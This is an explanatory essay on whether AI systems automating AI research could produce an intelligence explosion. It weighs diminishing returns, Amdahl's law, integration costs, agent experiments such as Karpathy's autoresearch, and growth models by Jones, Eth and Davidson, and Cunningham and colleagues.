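David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. An explosion within months requires even faster growth, sustained while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks such growth is improbable enough that its advocates need very strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

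Thorstad first argues that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

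His best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and two colleagues treat growth as the product of the number of researchers and their research productivity. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper put the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% for seed yields. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample, though some firms and decades were exceptions. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that extended the finding beyond the United States.

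Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If an improver can speed up the parts of an algorithm that take nine-tenths of its running time but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Physical limits matter too: in the best chips that Thorstad considers, the transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. (How far computing power and data hold back AI research in particular is a separate empirical matter.)

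Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects most readers to find implausible.

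He then asks whether Chalmers or Bostrom has overcome these doubts. He replies that the comparison with Turing is "local rather than global". It covers only one point on the growth curve, the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If Turing's design skill was far above average, the example doesn't show a small difference having a large effect.

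Thorstad finds five reasons for low recalcitrance in Bostrom's book. Three are plausible ways AI might improve: refining a computer emulation of a human brain, training on more data and running on better hardware. None gives a reason to expect the improvement to continue through many orders of magnitude. He thinks the other two, a single brilliant insight into software and a shift to general reasoning, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Bostrom's model also relied on the historical claim that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, when effort was in fact growing throughout, as the 18-fold increase shows.

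These objections are powerful against an explosion within months but much weaker against recursive amplification over a few generations. Thorstad says that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that aims only a little beyond current knowledge, though he warns that even a slow decline becomes large over many cycles. In the table above, making each gain 1% smaller than the last cuts the increase after 50 steps from 117-fold to 45-fold, which would still be extraordinary. To rule out such an increase, Thorstad would need to show that the decline is steep, and the historical evidence is about how steep it was for chips, crops and drugs.

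### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that there would be no intelligence explosion because intelligence depends on its environment. Mind Matters largely agrees with him in *The “superintelligent AI myth”* (2018). On this view, a person's intelligence lies partly in a body and a culture, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve less than one might expect. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between intelligence, which is an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with aids such as tools. People can do vastly more than their ancestors could ten thousand years ago, mainly because they have inherited better tools and more knowledge.

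Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method can beat brute-force search on optimisation problems chosen at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed by this use of a theorem he considers trivial. The theorem is a poor guide here because the problems of AI research, unlike random ones, have a great deal of structure, which is why human researchers do better than guessing.

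The argument from environment is better than the argument from the theorem, and it gives good reason to doubt the proportionality thesis. A model twice as good at reasoning might not do twice as much research if it still had the same chips, data and colleagues. But an AI can improve its surroundings as well as itself, so the argument doesn't rule out feedback loops in general. Much of an AI researcher's environment is software, which models already write. Chalmers lists a more sophisticated environment as one way to raise human intelligence.

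### More researchers, and better ones

Chip density kept doubling about every two years even as research productivity fell, because the industry kept adding researchers. Growth slows only if research productivity falls faster than research effort rises, so falling productivity alone does not determine whether AI progress would slow.

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled between 21 and 22 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. If AI systems did the research, and chips twice as dense let them do twice as much of it in a year, effort would double with each doubling of density while the difficulty rose by only 14%. Each doubling would then take about 57% as long as the one before. This is a version of what Yudkowsky calls the "fully naive" argument from Moore's law, the tendency of chip density to double every two years. If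 denser chips added only 10% to the research, however, each doubling would take about 4% longer than the last. In this rough calculation, ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both cases, so whether progress accelerates or slows depends on how much denser chips add to research. Economists use growth models to derive the exact condition for acceleration.

Thorstad considers whether AIs doing research might escape diminishing returns. He accepts that they would be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, and human research slows partly because there is so much to learn. But he replies that fishing-out, where the easier discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder, is a feature of the problem and affects any researcher. He is right about the difficulty, but how much gets discovered also depends on the number of researchers and how good they are.

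Yudkowsky expects better minds to bring higher returns than more minds of the same kind, and points out that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. The record of human research effort is a poor guide to whether he is right, because a chip company could hire more engineers but not engineers with redesigned brains. Nobody has historical data on a research workforce whose basic abilities improve every few months.

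Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the additional research effort to come from improvements to the AI itself. The chip industry drew its researchers from a growing economy, and an AI company can similarly run more copies of a model by buying more chips. Progress may then accelerate, but the acceleration depends on a growing outside input. With a fixed stock of chips, the company can increase its research effort only if better algorithms let it run more copies, or if each copy becomes a better researcher.

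### What "twice as intelligent" means

All these arguments use percentages of intelligence, but there is no agreed scale for calculating them. Psychologists can rank people by their test scores, but they can't tell from a ranking whether one person is 10% more intelligent than another. Chalmers recognised that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last on one scale, the same machines gain a fixed number of points each time on the logarithm of that scale, so their percentage gains keep shrinking.

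Whether progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. Each time a program's computing power multiplies by a given factor, its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rises by roughly the same number of points. Thorstad counts this as linear progress. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time, which is exponential progress.

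The same ambiguity affects the evidence on research productivity. Bloom and colleagues admit that the units of ideas are troublesome. They define an idea as a proportional improvement, and say a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on their work, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chips have become 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. The comment argues that it is unsurprising for another doubling to take more researchers than the first did.

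Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional *unit* of intelligence, and Thorstad argues against him that it has been rising. Between 1971 and 2014, the density of chips rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. Recalcitrance therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000 if measured per transistor added, but rose 18-fold if measured per doubling. Thorstad's conclusion thus requires his further claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, and that claim requires a scale for measuring intelligence.

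Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his article, is one candidate. Anthropic's figures for it rose 180-fold in two years, while Genewein and colleagues' estimate of growth in hardware, spending and algorithms comes to about a hundredfold over the same length of time. On this measure, performance has not obviously lagged behind resources. But time horizon is not proportional to intelligence, since a person who can finish a twelve-hour task is not 180 times as intelligent as one who gives up after four minutes.

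Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to reach hard goals in many fields without wasting computation. He warns that this definition may not suit the study of an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't correspond directly to most of what historians can observe. Chalmers suggests leaving intelligence out of the argument. His argument needs only some capacity that meets two conditions. People must be able to create machines with more of it than they have themselves, and increases in it must bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. He offers programming ability as a candidate.

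Programming ability has no natural unit either, but some of its results can be measured, including gains in algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory could test the proportionality thesis by counting the days it needs to double that efficiency. If the thesis is right and one generation of models halves the number of days, the next generation should halve it again.

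## When improvements to parts improve the whole

Whether separate gains make a laboratory better at making further improvements depends on how they combine. Suppose two changes each cut training time by 10% on their own. They are separable if each keeps its full effect when the other is present, so that training takes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the original time. They are complementary if together they save more than 19%, and interfering if they save less.

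A kernel that computes the same numbers in less time is normally separable from a change in the training data, because the network still learns exactly what it would have learned. Complementary improvements arise, for example, when a computer loads the next batch of data while its GPUs process the current one. If the two jobs take equally long, speeding up only one saves no time, but speeding up both shortens the run. Interference is common among changes to how the network learns. Two changes may correct the same flaw, leaving the second with little to correct. Or each may let the network learn in slightly bigger steps, and training stays stable with either change alone but not with both.

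### Amdahl's law

Improvements that do not interfere can still add much less than their size suggests, because each acts on only a share of the work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can divide among themselves. The same arithmetic applies to any process with several stages. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

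1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes 40 days of a 100-day research cycle, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 4 days and the other work still takes 60, so the cycle becomes 100/64, or about 1.56, times faster. If coding took no time at all, the factor would be 100/60, or about 1.67. A second tenfold improvement in coding would therefore shorten the cycle only from 64 days to 60.4. Doubling the speed of every stage would instead cut the original cycle to 50 days, which is shorter than the 60 days it would take if coding were instantaneous.

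The law also makes the stages complementary, so a laboratory that has sped up its coding gains proportionally more from speeding up its other work. Halving the 60 days of other work makes the original cycle 43% faster (100 days become 70), but the cycle with fast coding 88% faster (64 days become 34).

Amdahl's formula assumes that the amount of each kind of work stays the same, but researchers change what they do when one kind becomes faster. If coding took almost no time, they might write a monitor that spots a failing experiment on its first day, which would shorten the other 60 days. The 1.67 limit applies only if they keep doing the same work in the same way, but anyone who claims a larger speed-up has to explain how faster coding replaces the time-consuming stages.

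### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues put this arithmetic inside a feedback loop. In their example, overall algorithmic efficiency *A* depends on two necessary parts with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. The compute costs of the parts add up, and since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

AI helps improve only *A*₂, so *A*₁ stays constant. A better *A*₂ raises overall efficiency and leads to more capable models, which improve *A*₂ faster. Suppose each part initially requires 50 units of compute.

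| Doublings of *A*₂ so far | Cost of the part AI does not improve | Cost of the part AI improves | Total cost | Overall gain from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 11% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 6% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 3% |

A 1% improvement in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency by 1% times that part's share of the total cost. This gain is 0.5% at the start and 0.06% after four doublings. The feedback may at first be strong enough to accelerate progress, but it weakens as *A*₂ improves, and overall efficiency can never reach twice its original level. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It stalls unless AI also improves the other part, which comes to account for nearly all the cost. A spurt also ends when an algorithm reaches a low ceiling, as the half-efficient kernel does after one doubling.

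AI progress could therefore come in spurts, each beginning when models become useful at another part of the work. During a spurt, the overall pace would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. Telling them apart would require a laboratory to publish how its costs divide between the parts AI is improving and the parts it isn't. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which are expensive to check.

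### More tasks, or more work on the same tasks

In the two-part example, AI never learns to improve the other part. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lets the share of work that AI can do grow, and asks whether progress can still accelerate if the number of researchers and chips stays constant. He separates two ways in which better AI feeds back into research: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the amount of research a laboratory gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. He counts doing the same task better with the same compute as a gain in efficiency.

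Efficiency alone cannot sustain it. Suppose AI performs a share *α* of the tasks and becomes so efficient that this work is effectively unlimited. The research staff can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and output rises to at most

(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

times what they could do alone. Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At *σ* = 0 it cannot make up for it at all, and if AI performs 40% of the tasks the ceiling is 1.67, exactly as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's baseline is *σ* = 0.61, which gives a ceiling of about 3.7. So easier substitution more than doubles the ceiling without removing it. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that activities whose productivity does not grow take up an increasing share of costs.

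Gains in capability alone also cannot sustain growth. A laboratory with 100 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 200 more has the labour of 300 researchers at most. If its models learn to do additional tasks but become no more efficient, the laboratory can only spread the same chips over more of the work. Output may rise towards the 300-researcher level but not beyond it. Continued growth requires more efficient models, so that the same chips supply more AI labour.

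Tadepalli estimates the return in each channel as the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research produces. For efficiency, these are doublings of the available AI labour, and for capability, they are doublings of the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns must exceed 1, and they do in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the simulations draw on wide ranges of historical data. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so he considers it the more likely obstacle.

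The capability estimate is probably less reliable than the gap between the two numbers suggests. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Combined with the lengths of 96 METR tasks, this assumption implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But a task can be short and difficult. An experienced researcher may need ten minutes to decide that a promising line of work is a dead end, and a model that can write software for twelve hours may not have that judgement. If such tasks make up even a modest share of research, the human-only share will stop shrinking much earlier than the trend implies.

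### Integration cost

In both models, combining the parts takes no work or compute and loses no benefit. In practice, a laboratory needs work and compute to make a separately found improvement function inside the full system, and some of the benefit is lost. Some of that work and compute goes to testing. Twenty changes form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so nobody can try them all. A laboratory can safely skip most of the tests only if most of the changes do not affect one another.

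Herbert Simon described systems with this property in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact only weakly. To show the advantage, he imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds stable assemblies of ten parts and then joins them. The other adds parts one at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption per part, the second watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. The same structure lets an improver rework one assembly and leave the others alone.

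James McNerney and colleagues worked out how much interdependence slows improvement in *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011). Their imaginary technology consists of components that each have a cost, and a change to one component also changes others, so that *d* components change together. An innovator picks a component at random, draws new costs for all *d* of them, and keeps the result only if their total cost falls. Over many attempts, the cost of the technology falls in proportion to

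(number of attempts)^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* reflects how hard it is to find better components. Take *γ* = 1. If components are independent (*d* = 1), halving the cost requires a doubling of the total number of attempts. With *d* = 3 it requires eight times as many, and with *d* = 10 about a thousand times as many. When some components have many more connections than others, those few can hold back the whole design, and progress may alternate between long standstills and sudden jumps.

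Interdependence slows improvement but doesn't stop it. If AI agents let a laboratory double its total number of attempts every three months, a technology with *d* = 4 would still halve in cost every year. McNerney's innovator also works blindly, like evolution in Yudkowsky's comparison. A coding agent that edits a training program can adjust every line that relies on the one it changed, though it can foresee much less about the trained network.

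Gains from AI research may therefore involve a trade-off. Faster kernels are easy to integrate because they don't change the network's behaviour, but their potential is limited. Changes to the network's design, data or learning procedure have more potential but are also the most likely to interfere.

### What happened when agents' changes were combined

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested this on a small scale. He maintains *nanochat*, a compact program for training small language models. Its users compete to reduce the "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations. Karpathy had an AI coding agent try to improve the training of a 12-layer model, a set-up he called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that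 helped.

Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%, and credits all the improvements in that entry to autoresearch. Karpathy repeated the run five times. The larger model's error on held-out text was about the same as in the previous record, so the faster training had not produced a worse model. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter on AI engineering, reported him as saying that the changes were both additive and transferable.

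The transfer to 24 layers is the more informative result. At 12 layers, the agent tested each new change on top of the ones it had already kept, so the kept changes were bound to work together at that depth. The procedure did not guarantee that they would also work in a network twice as deep. But the leaderboard does not list the separate effect of each change at 24 layers, so the claim that all 20 were additive rests on Karpathy's post.

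The same project shows that transfer can fail. Its batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each adjustment, suited a 12-layer model, but Karpathy found that a 26-layer model did better with a batch twice as large. He then wrote a general rule for calculating batch size from depth. Models of every size could benefit only after this integration work. *nanochat* accepts only changes that work at all depths, and Karpathy weighs each gain against how much it complicates the code. In a laboratory that skipped this work, each awkward addition would make the next change harder.

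In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) found more trouble with transfer. They let one agent develop an unusual image-recognition network through about a hundred experiments over ten weeks. Some settings that had improved the network at small scale made it worse at a larger scale, and the agent had to tune them again. A single early change accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a small set of test images. Many component gains can thus add little in total, and the *nanochat* record shows a similar pattern. A dataset change suggested by a user cut the training time by 27%, far more than the agent's 20 changes combined.

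The agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's study changed one thing at a time and discarded any change that did not immediately help. This is an easy way to avoid interference between changes, but it cannot find improvements that help only in combination, like the faster data loading and faster processing described above. Safdar and Saadeldin recognise that the rule made the agent cautious, and suggest letting agents develop several versions of a design in parallel. Some of the weakness of automated research may therefore come from the procedure rather than the model.

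Other experiments suggest that agents can combine known methods well but rarely find new ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small model in as few steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The company found that the agents were very good at combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and relied on human records to keep improving.

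None of these experiments closed the self-improvement loop. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent tuned a much smaller and simpler model than the one that powered it. The program it edited had 630 lines, and a frontier model's training code is vastly longer. Karpathy accepted that the task is much more complex at that scale but called it "just engineering". His result makes that view more plausible, but a transfer from 12 layers to 24 is weak evidence that improvements would also transfer to a frontier model.

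### Lambert's friction and Hanson's many parts

Nathan Lambert, who works on training open language models, expects the engineering to absorb much of the gain. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but doubts that the process can keep amplifying itself without losing efficiency. He names three sources of friction.

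Lambert thinks automated research is too narrow. An agent can lower one measure of error, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product, lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert does this work himself, but his figure for the difficulty of integrating improvements is an estimate, not a measurement.

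He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas and because people have to supervise them. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Amdahl's law applies again. If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents can make it at most 20 times faster. The last source of friction is organisational, since people will keep deciding which projects receive expensive computing power.

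*Athanor* (2026), a study of agents that developed a post-training recipe together, has evidence for both sides of the argument about parallel work. As Lambert would predict of similar agents, all four had chosen the same public collection of training examples within the first hour, so they duplicated some work. But after hour 21, every new best model combined the training of several agents, and their separate gains added up to results that none of them had reached alone. The agents shared ideas and partly trained models within hours, and one of their methods was to merge the weights of separately trained models.

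Lambert concludes that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Friction alone does not imply this. If each generation of models would raise research output by 20% but friction halves the gain, the remaining 10% still compounds exponentially. Growth becomes linear only if the losses increase as the system improves. Lambert's reason to expect this is the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Whether the brake is strong enough to make growth linear depends on the same unsettled evidence about diminishing returns as Thorstad's argument.

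Robin Hanson has a deeper reason to doubt that one improvement could transform the whole. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a mind's power comes mostly from many pieces of knowledge and skill rather than from a few brilliant design principles. In a 2011 essay, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined someone looking for a general theory of how to make things better. People improve cars, schools and recipes in thousands of unrelated ways, and it would be odd to expect a single discovery to improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" may similarly be a label for many different abilities, in which case no single improvement would raise them all.

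The success of language models counts partly against Hanson, because one general training method brought large gains in translation, programming and mathematics. But it also fits his emphasis on content, because these models need enormous amounts of text. His argument is mainly about concentration. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, no single one is likely to put a project far ahead of the rest of the world. The whole field could still accelerate if AI helped to find those improvements faster.

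### General models and networks of services

Amdahl's law is most limiting for a tool that does one job. A general model can improve many stages at once, so a laboratory that upgrades its model may get better code, tests and analysis. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark reports that most people he meets at frontier laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly use them to write tests and check code. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and was describing people he meets, so this evidence is informal, but it suggests that AI assistance had already spread beyond a single stage.

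In the 100-day cycle above, suppose that planning and analysis take 30 of the 60 days outside coding, and waiting for experiments takes the other 30. A model that makes coding ten times faster and planning and analysis three times faster cuts the cycle to 44 days, a 2.27-fold speedup, compared with 1.67-fold if only coding improved and took no time at all. Waiting for experiments then accounts for 68% of the cycle, so further gains depend largely on the supply of computing power.

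A general model can also reduce the work of integrating new components. The same agent can write a component, run the full system and repair whatever the component broke, whereas a specialised optimiser leaves the repairs to people. Kahn reports that critics of autoresearch compared it to AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good network designs and settings. Karpathy replied that his agent could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The ability to change any part of the program matters when combining improvements, since an agent limited to a fixed list of settings cannot rewrite a part that keeps them from working together.

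The model also needs to improve in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that produce most economic value. Their feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so algorithmic progress could accelerate even if models' usefulness to the rest of the economy grew much more slowly. This weakens Lambert's objection that a model with lower error may not be more useful to its customers, but it does not answer his doubt that such a model will be better at designing experiments, because the loop needs that skill.

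The whole does not have to be a single agent either. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a model he called Comprehensive AI Services, in which he expected developers to automate AI research with many separate systems, each providing a limited service such as writing code, proposing a design or testing a result. Improved services would then help to develop the next ones. The recursion would take place in the research process, and no system would have to redesign itself or pursue goals beyond its own task. Drexler therefore accepted most of the argument for accelerating improvement but rejected the self-modifying agent that Yudkowsky had associated with it.

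*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a small version of such an arrangement. Each specialist agent works on one part of a training recipe, and the agents use a shared record of measured results to build on one another's changes. The agents improved their recipes by combining and transferring known techniques, but proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

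Drexler's arrangement keeps interference low only where the services stay separate. Developers can replace a testing service without disturbing the one that writes code, much as Simon's watchmaker could rework one assembly. In a general model, all the skills share one set of weights, so extra training on code may damage the model's writing. A collection of specialised models would avoid some of that damage but lose the main advantage of a general model, which is that one round of training can improve many stages of research together.

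## How strong the feedback must be to sustain itself

A laboratory that combines its separate gains into a model better at AI research will speed up only if that model adds more to research than the growing difficulty of finding improvements takes away. Economists compare such effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. For larger changes, a constant elasticity acts as an exponent, so four times as many researchers make twice as many discoveries (4^0.5 = 2).

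### Three kinds of growth

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and d*A*/d*t* for the speed at which it improves. If the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay constant, the simplest equation for the feedback is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*E*

Here *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *E* is the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to the level already reached. Better algorithms produce models that help more with research, which raises *E*. But the easiest discoveries have already been made, which lowers it.

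Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA*^(*E* − 1). If *E* is below 1, *A* keeps growing, but its growth rate falls as it rises. At *E* = 0.8, for example, *A* eventually grows as the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential. If *E* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If *E* is above 1, every advance raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

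Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*E* − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long. At *E* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and at *E* = 1.2 it takes about 13% less time. The table shows the effect in months if the first doubling takes a year.

| | *E* = 0.8 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
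| 5th doubling | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th doubling | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |
| First 10 doublings together | 242 | 120 | 70 |
| First 20 doublings together | 1,210 | 240 | 87 |
| All further doublings included | No limit | No limit | 93 |

At *E* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take 12/(1 − 0.871), or about 93 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it. He treats the asymptote as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must take over before then.

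### The strength of a loop

The equation is a simplified form of one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. For a research staff of size *L*, and leaving out a constant, Jones's equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, 1 − *β* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

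AI gives *A* another way to affect its own growth. Better algorithms lead to a more capable model, and the model speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The 1% improvement in algorithms then speeds up discovery by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6%.

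The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops are added together. If 1 − *β* is 0.5 and the other loop has a strength of 0.6, the total is *E* = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. If the laboratory can test only a few of the model's suggestions, so that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by just 0.1%, the loop's strength falls to 0.2 and *E* to 0.7, even though better algorithms still improve the models as much as before. To compensate, the link from algorithms to capability would have to become three times as strong. If any link is zero, the loop's strength is zero. The growth spurts described earlier end because one link weakens in this way.

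### When AI does all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the most favourable case for the loop. It assumes that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays constant, so further progress must come from software. Eth and Davidson call accelerating progress under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

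In a toy model, AI researchers write papers, and after enough papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The model starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples while the workforce only doubles. If each needs 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and they keep shortening so quickly that infinitely many would fit within 8 months. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

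Eth and Davidson express this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. The same condition follows from Jones's equation. Ord explains that a fixed stock of chips supplies an amount of AI labour proportional to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives *A* a total exponent of 1 − *β* + *λ*, which exceeds 1 if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds 1.

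Forethought takes its estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, which compared gains in several kinds of software with the growth of research effort. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean if AI did all the research and its copies did not duplicate each other's work.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
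| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. If the first doubling took a month at *r* = 1.4, the asymptote would be less than six months away. But the uncertainty range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which covers both fading and explosive progress. The estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. Those researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra computing power. A loop with a fixed stock of chips would lose that part.

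Progress could still be fast even if it slows over time. In the report's example with *r* = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold within a year. The first doubling is short because the AI workforce is so large. Eth and Davidson expect that a company able to train such a system could run millions of copies of it, and they guess that this would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. In the equation for *A*, this is a higher *k*, which makes progress faster but doesn't affect whether it then speeds up or slows down.

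### What one point of capability must add

No laboratory in 2026 had handed over all its research to AI, so the strength of the loop depended on how much a better model added to what people, AI systems and computers achieved together. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this in September 2026. They combined human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. In their model, the product of three factors must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

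The return to research is essentially Eth and Davidson's *r*, the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of research effort. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency had been tripling every year, and the leading laboratories' staff and chips had been growing at roughly the same rate, which gives a return of 1.

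The paper estimates the effect of better algorithms on capability from Epoch AI's data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. Because the ECI behaves like a logarithm, the paper measures capability as the exponential of the ECI score and finds an elasticity of about 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 ECI points.

The paper has almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so it calculates how large that effect would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

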